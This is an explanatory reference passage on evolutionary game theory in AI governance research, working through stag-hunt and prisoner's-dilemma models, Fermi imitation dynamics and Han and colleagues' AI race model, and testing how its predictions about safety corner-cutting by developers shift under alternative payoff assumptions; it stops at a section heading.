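# Evolutionary game theory in AI governance research: which predictions are robust and which depend on modelling choices

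## What is evolutionary game theory, and why use it to study AI governance?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread in a population whose members copy whatever earns more. It began in biology, where John Maynard Smith and George Price used it in 1973 to explain contests between animals. Payoffs stood for offspring, so a way of fighting that left more descendants became more common, even though no animal had to understand why. Social scientists later replaced inheritance with imitation. Since 2019, researchers have applied the method to AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how companies and states develop artificial intelligence. They mostly ask when developers will skip safety precautions to move faster, and what would stop them.

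### One game, two dilemmas

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player gains or loses under every combination of choices. For example, two AI developers might each choose between Safe (follow safety precautions, which costs money and slows development) and Unsafe (skip them). The payoff matrix below shows the payoffs to the developer whose choice is listed on the left. No published model uses these numbers, and all calculations with them are this reference's own.

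| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 3 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two. If its rival plays Safe, a developer earns 4 by playing Safe and 3 by playing Unsafe, so two Safe developers have no reason to switch. If its rival plays Unsafe, a developer earns 0 by playing Safe and 2 by playing Unsafe, so two Unsafe developers also stay put, although both would earn more if both played Safe. Theorists call such a game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

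If a developer that cuts corners alone earns 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe now gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play Unsafe. Each developer then gets 2, although each would get 4 if both played Safe. In the stag hunt, each developer will play Safe if it has good reason to expect the other to. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that expectation does not help, because Unsafe gives the higher payoff even against a rival who is certain to play Safe. Somebody has to change the payoffs.

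### Copying instead of calculating

Classical game theory assumes that each player works out their best choice knowing that everyone else is doing the same. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, object that this is often unrealistic even with two players, since A must think about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. The assumption also doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach in the stag hunt, because both are consistent with rational play.

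The evolutionary approach replaces the two calculating players with a population. Each member has a fixed strategy and earns the average of what that strategy gets against the others, and strategies that earn more gain adherents. In a very large population the replicator equation describes the result. If $x$ is the share playing Safe, $\pi_S$ the average payoff of Safe and $\bar{\pi}$ the average payoff of the whole population, then the share changes at the rate

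$$\dot{x} = x(\pi_S - \bar{\pi}) = x(1-x)(\pi_S - \pi_U).$$

Safe spreads while it earns more than Unsafe and shrinks while it earns less. In the stag hunt above, when a share $x$ of the population plays Safe, Safe earns $4x$ on average and Unsafe earns $3x + 2(1-x) = 2 + x$. The difference is $3x - 2$, which is zero when two-thirds of the population plays Safe. If the share starts above two-thirds, everyone ends up Safe. If it starts at 60%, Safe developers earn 2.4 and Unsafe developers earn 2.6, so copying spreads Unsafe until everyone earns 2, although everyone would earn 4 if all played Safe. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the difference is $x - 2$, which is negative at every starting point, so Safe always dies out. With some other payoffs, each strategy does better when it is rare, and the population settles into a stable mixture.

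Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, a few newcomers with another strategy cannot spread. This is the case if the newcomers earn less against the established strategy than it earns against itself, or if they earn the same but do worse against other newcomers than the established strategy does. Both Safe and Unsafe are stable in the stag hunt (4 > 3 and 2 > 0), but only Unsafe is stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

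Traulsen and Hauert explain that the replicator equation follows when people imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. If people instead switch to anything better, however small the gain, the result is a different equation. If they choose the best reply to the current population, they can revive a strategy that nobody uses any more, which pure imitators never do.

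### Finite populations: the version most AI work uses

The replicator equation leaves no room for luck. In a population of ten or a hundred, a bad strategy can catch on by chance and a good one can disappear, so most models of AI development use a finite population and compute probabilities. The usual procedure starts by drawing two members at random. One of them, the learner, compares payoffs with the other, the role model, and copies the role model's strategy with probability

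$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{role model}} - \pi_{\text{learner}})}}.$$

This is the Fermi rule, named after a function in statistical physics. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to cover the range from random copying to strict imitation of the more successful. The selection strength $\beta$ sets where a population falls on that range. If the role model earns one unit more than the learner, the learner copies with probability 0.5 when $\beta = 0$, 0.52 when $\beta = 0.1$, 0.73 when $\beta = 1$, and almost 1 when $\beta = 10$. Learners sometimes copy a strategy that earns less, and they do so more often when $\beta$ is smaller.

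The formula depends only on the difference between two payoffs, so a subsidy that every developer receives regardless of conduct changes nothing. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) shows that Fermi imitation can become completely insensitive to some parameters of a game. Doubling every payoff also has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs.

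Copying alone cannot bring in a strategy that nobody uses, so the models add mutation. With a small probability $\mu$ a member tries a strategy at random, which modellers read as experiment or error. The fixation probability is then the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the entire population. For one Safe developer among $N - 1$ Unsafe ones it is

$$\rho_S = \left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \prod_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\beta[\pi_S(j) - \pi_U(j)]}\right)^{-1},$$

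where $\pi_S(j)$ and $\pi_U(j)$ are the average payoffs when $j$ developers play Safe. Each factor in the product compares the odds of losing a Safe developer with the odds of gaining one, at one step on the way from a single newcomer to the whole population. If payoffs make no difference, every factor is 1 and the probability is $1/N$, which serves as the benchmark for a strategy that neither gains nor loses from selection.

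Most of the AI models also use the small-mutation limit, which assumes that mutations are so rare that a mutant's strategy either takes over or dies out before the next mutation occurs. The population is then almost always uniform, with every developer playing the same strategy. With three strategies and 100 developers, the population has 5,151 possible compositions, and the limit reduces them to the three uniform ones. Fixation probabilities determine the chances of moving between these three states, and the stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each.

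Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use the rare-mutation limit in *To regulate or not*, the source of the standard model of an AI race, because it makes computation easier. They say that their analytical results do not depend on it. The limit suits stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas better than games with a stable mixture of strategies. Traulsen and Hauert note that in games with a stable mixture, the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with population size, so mutations would have to be extremely rare for the assumption to hold. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) still uses the same Fermi rule with rare mutation and the same kind of calculation.

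### The stag hunt among ten developers

In a population of ten developers playing the stag hunt with $\beta = 0.1$, a lone Safe developer earns 0, while the nine others average about 2.1. Safe developers earn more than Unsafe ones only when at least eight of the ten play Safe. Even so, Safe has a 5.6% chance of spreading from one newcomer to the whole population, because at such a low $\beta$, developers often copy others who earn less than they do. The chance is 11.3% for an Unsafe newcomer in a Safe population, compared with 10% for a neutral strategy.

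The population leaves the all-Safe state at a rate proportional to 11.3 and the all-Unsafe state at a rate proportional to 5.6. Over the long run it therefore spends about 33% of its time all Safe and 67% all Unsafe. For this game the ratio of the two fixation probabilities has a simple form:

$$\frac{\rho_U}{\rho_S} = e^{\beta(N+4)/2}.$$

If $N$ increases to 100, the size that Han and colleagues use, while $\beta$ stays at 0.1 and the payoffs stay the same, the ratio rises from 2 to about 181. Safe's share of the time falls to half a percent.

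Unsafe has the advantage here because it is risk dominant: it takes over a population of Safe developers more easily than the reverse. In a large population under the Fermi rule, Safe is risk dominant at any positive selection strength when

$$\pi_{SS} + \pi_{SU} > \pi_{US} + \pi_{UU},$$

where $\pi_{SU}$ is what Safe earns against Unsafe, and so on. The condition compares the two strategies against a rival who tosses a coin. In the example Safe earns 4 + 0 and Unsafe 3 + 2, so Unsafe wins by 5 to 4, even though a population of Safe developers earns twice as much as a population of Unsafe ones. Much of the AI literature is about this gap between the outcome that is best for the group and the outcome that imitation favours.

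A stationary distribution averages over a run long enough for the population to switch back and forth many times, and an AI race may end well before that. A figure of 33% Safe doesn't describe next year's behaviour or the share of firms that will be careful at any given moment.

### How the method reached AI governance

In January 2019, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out a research agenda in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They observed that modellers had already applied game theory to climate change and nuclear war, but hardly at all to competition between AI developers. The main exception was a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. That model did not let teams adapt their strategies over time, nor did it cover rewards or punishments. The agenda was to build baseline models of the race and then add two kinds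 of incentive. Teams impose the first kind on each other, for example by refusing to share knowledge with a careless rival. An institution with a budget provides the second.

The agenda included a first result, which was that teams that always skipped precautions dominated over a large range of parameters when the prize for winning was high. Teams that started out careful and then copied their rival lost, because one careful opening round had already put them behind. Such reciprocity is a standard route to cooperation in ordinary repeated games, so the finding was a reason to treat AI races as a separate problem. The standard race model, published in a journal in 2020, grew out of this work.

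A separate line of work began with *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020). LaCroix and Mohseni believed they were the first to apply the framework to AI safety and ethics. They studied voluntary ethics guidelines, of which one survey had counted 84, and asked under what conditions people would follow them when nobody enforces them.

Researchers who use evolutionary game theory to study AI governance most often justify it by the scarcity of data. Han and colleagues appeal to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely adopted. With models, researchers can explore possible races before there are records of real ones. But the scarcity of data also weakens their results. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, concedes that regulators would still need estimates of the risk and the gain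 from cutting corners, and that the data for these estimates usually don't exist at an early stage. A model can show that regulation helps if the risk lies between two thresholds, but it can't show where the risk of an actual technology lies.

Another reason to use evolutionary game theory is bounded rationality. People and organisations have limited information and limited capacity to process it, and copying a successful rival demands far less of them than solving a game. This is a fair objection to assuming perfect calculation, but it does not establish that AI companies imitate one another, since an organisation can fall short of full rationality in many other ways.

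Evolutionary game theory seems to suit AI governance best when the interest is in how norms change. In its models, a strategy's success depends on how many others use it, so they can represent a safety practice that benefits its adopters only once it is common. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, argues that finding a balance between over-regulation and laissez-faire requires understanding how competition unfolds and how governance alters it, and that dynamic models suit this task. Nash equilibrium on its own identifies resting points, but not how a population gets from one to another.

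### The first doubt: who is the population?

A few large firms lead the development of the most capable AI systems, and it is not obvious that so few firms can be modelled as a population of imitators. Han's illustration has 100 development teams, which he describes as companies or nations, but the 2019 agenda acknowledged that a race might end with only two teams left. Large firms also employ people to anticipate what rivals will do, and they often cannot see what a rival's safety work costs or earns, which they would need to know to make the comparison that the Fermi rule requires.

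A small population also changes the mathematics. Suppose the lone corner-cutter in the stag hunt earns 1.5 instead of 3. The condition for risk dominance now favours Safe, by 4 to 3.5, and in a population of 100 Safe takes over more easily than Unsafe. Among five developers, Unsafe still takes over more easily. This is because developers don't compete against themselves, so a lone Safe developer faces four Unsafe rivals, while each of those faces three Unsafe rivals and one Safe one. The advantage switches from Unsafe to Safe at a population of eight. A rule derived for large populations can therefore give the wrong answer for an industry with five leading firms.

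One reply is to model a different population, as LaCroix and Mohseni do with individual AI researchers grouped into laboratories or university departments. Researchers are numerous and can see much of what the others do, which makes imitation more plausible, but few of them decide whether a company delays a product. LaCroix and Mohseni also apply their conclusions to the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The mathematics can be applied equally well to all of these populations, so the case for using any one of them has to rest on evidence about how its members behave.

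### What counts as a robust prediction

A prediction is robust if its direction stays the same when we replace one defensible assumption with another. The stag hunt gives one robust prediction and one fragile one. The table shows the long-run share of time in which the whole population plays Safe, with $\beta = 0.1$, before and after the corner-cutter's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5.

| Number of developers | Payoff of 3 | Payoff of 1.5 |
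|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 48% |
| 10 | 33% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 91% |

Making corner-cutting less profitable raises Safe's share in every row. The increase ranges from 9 to about 90 percentage points depending on the number of developers, which also affects whether Safe ends up with the majority.

LaCroix and Mohseni argue that results in this field should hold under changes to both the payoffs and the learning process. They report that a smaller payoff sacrifice from cooperating, smaller groups and a higher perceived risk of failure favour cooperation across the whole range of their model's payoffs, for any positive and finite selection strength and any mutation rate short of complete randomness. This tests the model's parameters thoroughly, but it keeps the Fermi rule and the assumption that groups form at random. Replacing either could matter more than changing $\beta$.

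Researchers therefore need to vary three kinds of assumption. The first is the payoffs: what speed is worth, who bears the damage when something goes wrong, and whether a race has one winner. The second is who interacts with whom, including how many competitors there are and whether everyone meets and copies everyone else. The third is how actors learn, whether by imitating the successful, calculating a best reply or trial and error, and how often they make mistakes.

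## What does the standard model of an AI race assume and predict?

Han and colleagues made simple choices about interaction and learning in the standard race model. 100 developers meet in pairs, with every pair equally likely, and copy one another by the Fermi rule with rare mutation. The payoffs are more elaborate and describe two teams racing to build the AI system that will dominate some field. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that the same model could describe a patent race or a race for a new drug.

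### A single round

The race is $W$ steps long. In every round, each team plays Safe or Unsafe. A Safe team bears a cost $c$ and advances one step, while an Unsafe team bears no cost and advances $s > 1$ steps. In a race of 100 steps with $s = 1.5$, a team that always plays Safe needs 100 rounds to finish, and one that always plays Unsafe needs about 67.

In each round, the market pays a total of $b$ for the teams' intermediate products, and the teams split it in proportion to their speeds. The first team to complete all the steps also wins a prize $B$, which is much larger than $b$. Teams that finish together share the prize.

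A team that plays Unsafe runs two risks. In each round, it may be found out, with probability $p_{fo}$, in which case it earns nothing for that round and a Safe rival takes the whole market. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned in the race. The probability of a setback is $p_r$ for a team that always plays Unsafe and $p_r/2$ for a team that plays Unsafe half the time.

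Han and colleagues usually set $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$. Without detection, one round then gives these payoffs to the team on the left:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | $b/2 - c = 1$ | $b/(s+1) - c = 0.6$ |
| **Unsafe** | $sb/(s+1) = 2.4$ | $b/2 = 2$ |

A team earns more by playing Unsafe whatever the other team chooses, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But two Unsafe teams also earn more than two Safe ones, so a single round is not a dilemma. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave human participants the same four payoffs and note that mutual Unsafe play does not in itself lower payoffs. A conflict appears only over the whole race, once the setback is taken into account. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models playing the same game, describes the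 tension in the same way.

If corner-cutting is detected with probability $p_{fo} = 0.5$, Safe earns 1 against Safe and 1.8 against Unsafe, while Unsafe earns 1.2 against Safe and 1.5 against Unsafe (this reference's own arithmetic, from the paper's formulas). Cutting corners still earns more against a careful rival, but being careful now earns more against a corner-cutter, because the careful team often has the market to itself.

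### The whole race

Each developer in the model follows one of three strategies throughout the race. Always Safe plays Safe in every round, and Always Unsafe plays Unsafe. Conditionally Safe plays Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

Success is the average payoff per round. For the two unconditional strategies, without detection, it is:

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
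|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | $\frac{B}{2W} + 1$ | $0.6$ |
| **Always Unsafe** | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + 2.4\right)$ | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + 2\right)$ |

Two Safe teams finish together after $W$ rounds and split the prize, so each earns $B/2W$ per round. An Unsafe team racing a Safe one takes the whole prize after only $W/s$ rounds, so it earns $sB/W$ per round. Two Unsafe teams also finish early, but they split the prize. The factor $(1-p_r)$ is the chance of avoiding a setback.

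Conditionally Safe behaves like Always Safe when it meets a safe strategy. Against Always Unsafe, it falls behind in the first round and then matches its rival's speed to the end. With $s = 1.5$, it finishes half a step behind, and the rival wins the whole prize.

How much the prize matters depends on how many rounds it takes to win. Han and colleagues set the prize, $B$, at 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, or 25 times the market's revenue of 4. In a race of a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 per round, and teams care only about revenue along the way. Han and colleagues call the first case the early regime and the second the late regime.

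### Short races, where the prize decides

In the early regime we can ignore revenue and the cost of precautions. If we also take $B/2W$ as the unit, the payoffs become:

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always Unsafe** | $2s(1-p_r)$ | $s(1-p_r)$ |

A population of Safe developers does better than a population of Unsafe ones when $1 > s(1-p_r)$, which is the same as

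$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Imitation favours Safe when Safe is risk dominant. That requires $1 + 0 > 2s(1-p_r) + s(1-p_r)$, or

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

For $s = 1.5$ these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues use them to divide races into three zones. In the innovation zone, Unsafe is better for the group and spreads. In the dilemma zone, Safe is better for the group but Unsafe spreads. In the compliance zone, Safe is better for the group and spreads. Both thresholds also hold for Conditionally Safe, because it wins no part of the prize against Always Unsafe and its retaliation only reduces the rival's revenue, which matters little in a short race.

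The paper treats the dilemma zone as one region, but it contains two different games. Against a Safe rival, a team stops gaining from playing Unsafe when $1 > 2s(1-p_r)$, that is, when $p_r$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2s)$, or 0.67 in the example. The second column of the table below comes from this report's own calculations.

| Setback probability | Game | Better for the group | Imitation favours | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
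| Below 0.33 | No conflict | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

The difference matters for policy because a credible assurance that the rival will be careful might be enough at $p_r = 0.7$ but not at 0.5.

The compliance zone is still a stag hunt, so an industry in which everyone cuts corners can stay that way. With Han and colleagues' values ($B$ = 10,000, $W = 100$, 100 developers, $\beta = 0.1$) and no detection, the long-run distribution is almost entirely Unsafe at $p_r = 0.75$ and almost entirely Safe at 0.80. But at 0.80, by this report's calculation, one Always Safe developer in an otherwise Unsafe population has a chance of about 1 in $10^{15}$ of converting everybody. At 0.90 the chance is about 1 in 6,600. Han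 and colleagues say that regulating unsafe behaviour would have no effect in the compliance zone. This is true of the long-run distribution, but an industry that starts out Unsafe at $p_r = 0.80$ would stay Unsafe for any length of time that matters to a regulator.

The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time worth 50% more. If developers counted their total winnings instead, two Unsafe teams would split the same prize as two Safe ones but also risk a setback. Safe would then be better for the group at any positive $p_r$, and the dilemma zone would stretch from 0 to 0.67. Measuring per round is reasonable if the winner of one race can move straight on to the next, but it is harder to defend for a race that happens only once.

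### Long races, where revenue decides

In the late regime we can ignore the prize. Without detection, the average payoffs per round approach these values:

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Conditionally Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Conditionally Safe** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Always Unsafe** | $2.4(1-p_r)$ | $2(1-p_r)$ | $2(1-p_r)$ |

Safe is better for the group when $1 > 2(1-p_r)$, that is, when $p_r$ exceeds 0.5. Always Safe is risk dominant against Always Unsafe when $1 + 0.6 > 4.4(1-p_r)$, which requires $p_r$ above 0.64. Conditionally Safe is risk dominant against Always Unsafe when $1 + 2 > 4(1-p_r)$, which requires $p_r$ above only 0.25.

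Between 0.25 and 0.5, then, Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe even though the group would earn more if everyone cut corners. Imitation can therefore make developers too careful in a long race, whereas in a short race it makes them too reckless.

Between 0.5 and 0.64, Safe is better for the group, but only Conditionally Safe can resist Always Unsafe. Even a Conditionally Safe population isn't secure. Always Safe and Conditionally Safe earn the same when they meet, so Always Safe can replace Conditionally Safe by chance, and Always Unsafe can then take over more easily.

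The change from one regime to the other is gradual. The next table gives the thresholds for races of different lengths, with everything else unchanged. The thresholds are this report's own calculations and include both prize and revenue.

| Rounds a Safe team needs ($W$) | Safe is better for the group above | Imitation favours Conditionally Safe above | Imitation favours Always Safe above |
|---|---|---|---|
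| 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The threshold for Conditionally Safe falls below the group's at about 9,100 rounds. This agrees with Han and colleagues, who place the late regime beyond 10,000 steps.

### Should regulators ever encourage risk-taking?

Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should promote speed if the race is long and the risk is fairly low. When $p_r = 0.4$, two Unsafe teams can expect 1.2 each per round after allowing for setbacks, while two Safe teams get 1 each. Yet in a population of only Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe developers, with the paper's values for population size and selection strength, everyone is Conditionally Safe about 95% of the time, and the industry then earns a sixth less than it could.

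"Better for the group" here means a higher average payoff for the developers, so harm to anyone else doesn't count. The example also makes precautions very expensive. Without detection, the group's threshold in a long race is $2c/b$, which is the share of its revenue that a Safe team spends on precautions. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, that share is half. If it were a tenth, the group would be better off Safe whenever $p_r$ exceeded 0.1.

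The payoff of 2 that Conditionally Safe earns against Always Unsafe has a further problem. Both teams play Unsafe after the first round, but only Always Unsafe bears the risk of a setback. This would make sense if only winners could suffer a setback, since Conditionally Safe finishes just behind. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the model in roughly that way, tying the risk to the precautions that the winning team skipped, and Fernández Domingos and Han also apply the setback only to teams that win or tie. But Han and colleagues' own description makes the probability of a setback depend on how often a team itself plays Unsafe, and by that rule Conditionally Safe should run almost the full risk.

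If it does, its payoff against Always Unsafe falls from 2 to $2(1-p_r)$, and the threshold for Conditionally Safe rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the same as the group's threshold. At $p_r = 0.4$ the population now spends 27% of its time Conditionally Safe instead of 95%, and developers are no longer too careful. So without detection, the case for encouraging risk-taking depends on the assumption that a team that comes second can cut corners for almost the whole race without danger. The same assumption makes Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe coexist in a stable mixture whenever $p_r$ is below 0.5, and the small-mutation limit is least suitable for outcomes like stable mixtures.

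With enough detection, the conclusion no longer depends on this assumption. At $p_{fo} = 0.5$, Always Safe is risk dominant against Always Unsafe at every value of $p_r$, but the group does better with Unsafe until $p_r$ reaches 0.33. Below that value, monitoring makes corner-cutting unprofitable even though the group would benefit from it. This mismatch appears once $p_{fo}$ exceeds about 0.18 (this reference's own arithmetic). Encouraging risk-taking in this case would simply mean monitoring less, which is the much more ordinary advice not to police practices that are nearly harmless.

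### What the authors predict for regulation

Han and colleagues draw several lessons from the model for policymakers:

- The time-scale of a race determines which kind of regulation can help. In short races regulators may need to restrain Unsafe behaviour, and in long ones they may need to encourage it.
- In a short race, regulation raises welfare only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is low, it sacrifices the gains from faster innovation.
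- In short races the most important lever is the speed that teams gain by cutting corners. In long races it is monitoring.
- More monitoring isn't always better. In long races with low to intermediate risk, developers' average payoff falls as detection rises. When the risk is high, it peaks at an intermediate level of detection.
- As in the 2019 agenda, reciprocity doesn't rescue a short race, which Han and colleagues give as their reason for studying sanctions and rewards.

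Writing for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) added that a single rule for all AI races would work badly, and that the races expected to end soonest will be the most important to regulate.

Slowing down teams that cut corners can create a dilemma where there was none. Lowering $s$ lowers both early thresholds but also moves them further apart. The dilemma zone has a width of $2/(3s)$, which is 0.22 at $s = 3$ and 0.44 at $s = 1.5$. At $p_r = 0.5$, a race is in the innovation zone when $s = 3$ but in the dilemma zone when $s = 1.5$. For any $p_r$ below 0.67, reducing $s$ makes imitation favour Safe only if it removes the speed advantage altogether, because an Unsafe team that is even slightly faster still takes the whole prize.

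The advice to establish the time-scale is also difficult to follow. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* (2021), Han, Santos and colleagues expected self-driving cars to overtake average human drivers fairly soon, and AI that can do anything humans do to take very long. But the regime depends on how $B/W$ compares with $b$, not on length alone, so a race that is a hundred times longer is in the same regime if its prize is a hundred times larger. The most general AI systems might take the longest to build and also bring the largest prize. A regulator would therefore need to estimate $B$, $W$ and $b$, as well as the risk and the gain from cutting corners.

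### The checks the authors ran

To test their results, Han and colleagues varied the selection strength $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 in short races and from 0.01 to 1 across both regimes, and found the same broad pattern. The same $\beta$ produces much stronger selection in a short race, though, because payoffs there differ by tens of units. At $\beta = 0.1$, a learner copies a rival earning 30 more with a probability of 95%. In the long race the differences are closer to 1, so copying is almost random. As the risk rises, Unsafe behaviour therefore disappears abruptly in a short race and gradually in a long one.

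They also removed Conditionally Safe from the short race, which did not move the boundaries. Which strategies are included matters more in a long race. Without Conditionally Safe or detection, the dilemma lies between 0.5 and 0.64, and more safety is needed in that range.

Another check made an exposed team lose its revenue for many rounds instead of one. Short races didn't change, because revenue hardly matters in them. In long races, the effect was the same as certain detection in every round. The final checks allowed more than two teams to compete and made a setback hurt the Safe rival too. The three zones remained in most cases, but their sizes changed. With shared setbacks, the dilemma zone in long races shrank and eventually disappeared.

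None of these checks varies the rule that whoever finishes first gets the entire prize, however small the lead. In short races, the model's results depend mostly on that rule, because a careful team that narrowly loses gets nothing.

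## Which predictions change when the payoffs change?

Several payoff rules in the standard race model have equally defensible alternatives, and some of these change its conclusions considerably. The table gives the two thresholds for the setback probability in a short race with $s = 1.5$ and shows how they change when one assumption is altered. The calculations in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named. For short races, they ignore revenue and the cost of precautions, and they use payoffs per round, as Han and colleagues do.

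| Assumption | Safe is better overall above | Imitation favours Safe above |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| The slower team gets 25% of the prize | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| The slower team gets 40% of the prize | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A surviving rival inherits a failed team's prize | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Each setback costs outsiders as much as the prize | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Each setback costs outsiders ten times the prize | 0.02 | 0.78 |
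| One team's setback ruins both teams | 0.18 | 0.71 |

"Overall" refers to the developers alone, except in the two rows about outsiders, which count both.

### Sharing the prize

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with the standard model, criticises existing models for focusing largely on winner-takes-all races and arms races. Han and colleagues point out that open and proprietary AI models may coexist, each with its own uses and prices, and that rival laboratories can test safety together or share profits. But they also describe AI development as often showing "winner-takes-most dynamics", so they don't expect an even split. *Humans Are More Diverse*, also from 2026, still uses a winner-takes-all race, in which the leader receives the whole final prize unless there is a tie, when the tied leaders divide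 it.

To relax the rule, let the slower team receive a share $L$ of the prize. As the unit, take what each of two Safe teams earns per round. An Unsafe team ends the race in two-thirds of the time, so its Safe rival's share is worth $2sL = 3L$ per round. The Unsafe team expects $3(1-L)(1-p_r)$. Two Safe teams still earn 1 each and two Unsafe teams $1.5(1-p_r)$ each, because teams that finish together split the prize as before. Safe is then risk dominant when

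$$1 + 3L > (1-p_r)(4.5 - 3L).$$

With $L = 0$ this gives the familiar 0.78. The threshold falls to 0.69 if the runner-up gets a tenth of the prize and to 0.53 if it gets a quarter. At $L = 0.4$ it is 0.33, which is also where Safe becomes better for the group, so the dilemma zone disappears.

A Safe team would get a share of 0.4 if the two teams divided the prize in proportion to their speeds, which is how Han and colleagues already divide revenue. Applying the same rule to the prize removes the dilemma zone in short races for any speed advantage, so the zone exists only because they treat the prize differently from revenue. If the slower team gets more than its proportional share, developers become too careful. With an equal split, imitation favours Safe above 0.17, although the group does better with Unsafe up to 0.33.

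Sharing also changes the kind of game. At $L = 0.4$ and $p_r$ between 0.20 and 0.44, each strategy does better against the other than against itself, so a large population settles into a mixture. At $p_r = 0.4$, 79% of developers play Safe, and the average payoff is 1.04, slightly above the 1 that an all-Safe population would earn.

How far the threshold falls depends on how payoffs are counted. If a Safe team must complete all its own rounds before it collects anything, the threshold falls to 0.60 at $L = 0.25$ and 0.45 at $L = 0.4$. If developers compare total winnings, it falls from 0.67 to 0.40 and 0.18 at the same values of $L$. In both versions, a larger share for the runner-up always makes Safe more likely to spread, but the dilemma disappears only with an equal split.

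In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) find a similar effect among players who calculate instead of imitating. They take the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and add a windfall clause, which is a commitment by AI firms to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A parameter called enmity measures how much teams mind a rival winning. It is 0 if a rival's victory is as good as their own and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

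Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The winner then chooses a safety level of 0.4, and its expected payoff is also 0.4. Now suppose all firms pledge 71% of the prize to causes they like slightly better than a rival's victory, so that their enmity toward these causes is 0.4. Winning and losing become more alike, which reduces the effective enmity to 0.2. The winner then chooses full safety, and its expected payoff rises to 0.71 even after the donation.

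Bova and his co-authors find that firms gain more from a windfall clause when the competition is more dangerous. They add that one could analyse the standard evolutionary model in the same way. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and they acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Who wins when the leader fails?

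The standard model also assumes that when an Unsafe team suffers a setback, nobody gets its winnings. A Safe rival therefore earns no part of the prize even if the team ahead of it fails. Han and colleagues treat revenue differently, letting a team that escapes detection take the whole market when its rival is found out.

Suppose instead that a surviving team inherits the prize. A Safe team facing an Unsafe one now wins whenever the Unsafe team has a setback. It needs the full length of the race to do so, which makes its expected payoff $2p_r$ per round instead of 0. Two Unsafe teams also gain, because either can take everything if only the other fails. If their setbacks are independent, each expects

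$$1.5(1-p_r)\left[(1-p_r) + 2p_r\right] = 1.5(1-p_r^2).$$

Safe is better for the group when $1 > 1.5(1-p_r^2)$, or $p_r$ above 0.58. It is risk dominant when $1 + 2p_r > 3(1-p_r) + 1.5(1-p_r^2)$, or $p_r$ above 0.59. The dilemma zone between these thresholds almost disappears, even though every completed race still has one winner.

This variant suits a setback after which a competitor can carry on, such as a failed product or a lost licence, but is much less suited to a disaster that closes the whole market. The size of the dilemma zone therefore depends on the kind of setback, which the single probability $p_r$ does not specify.

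### Harm to people outside the race

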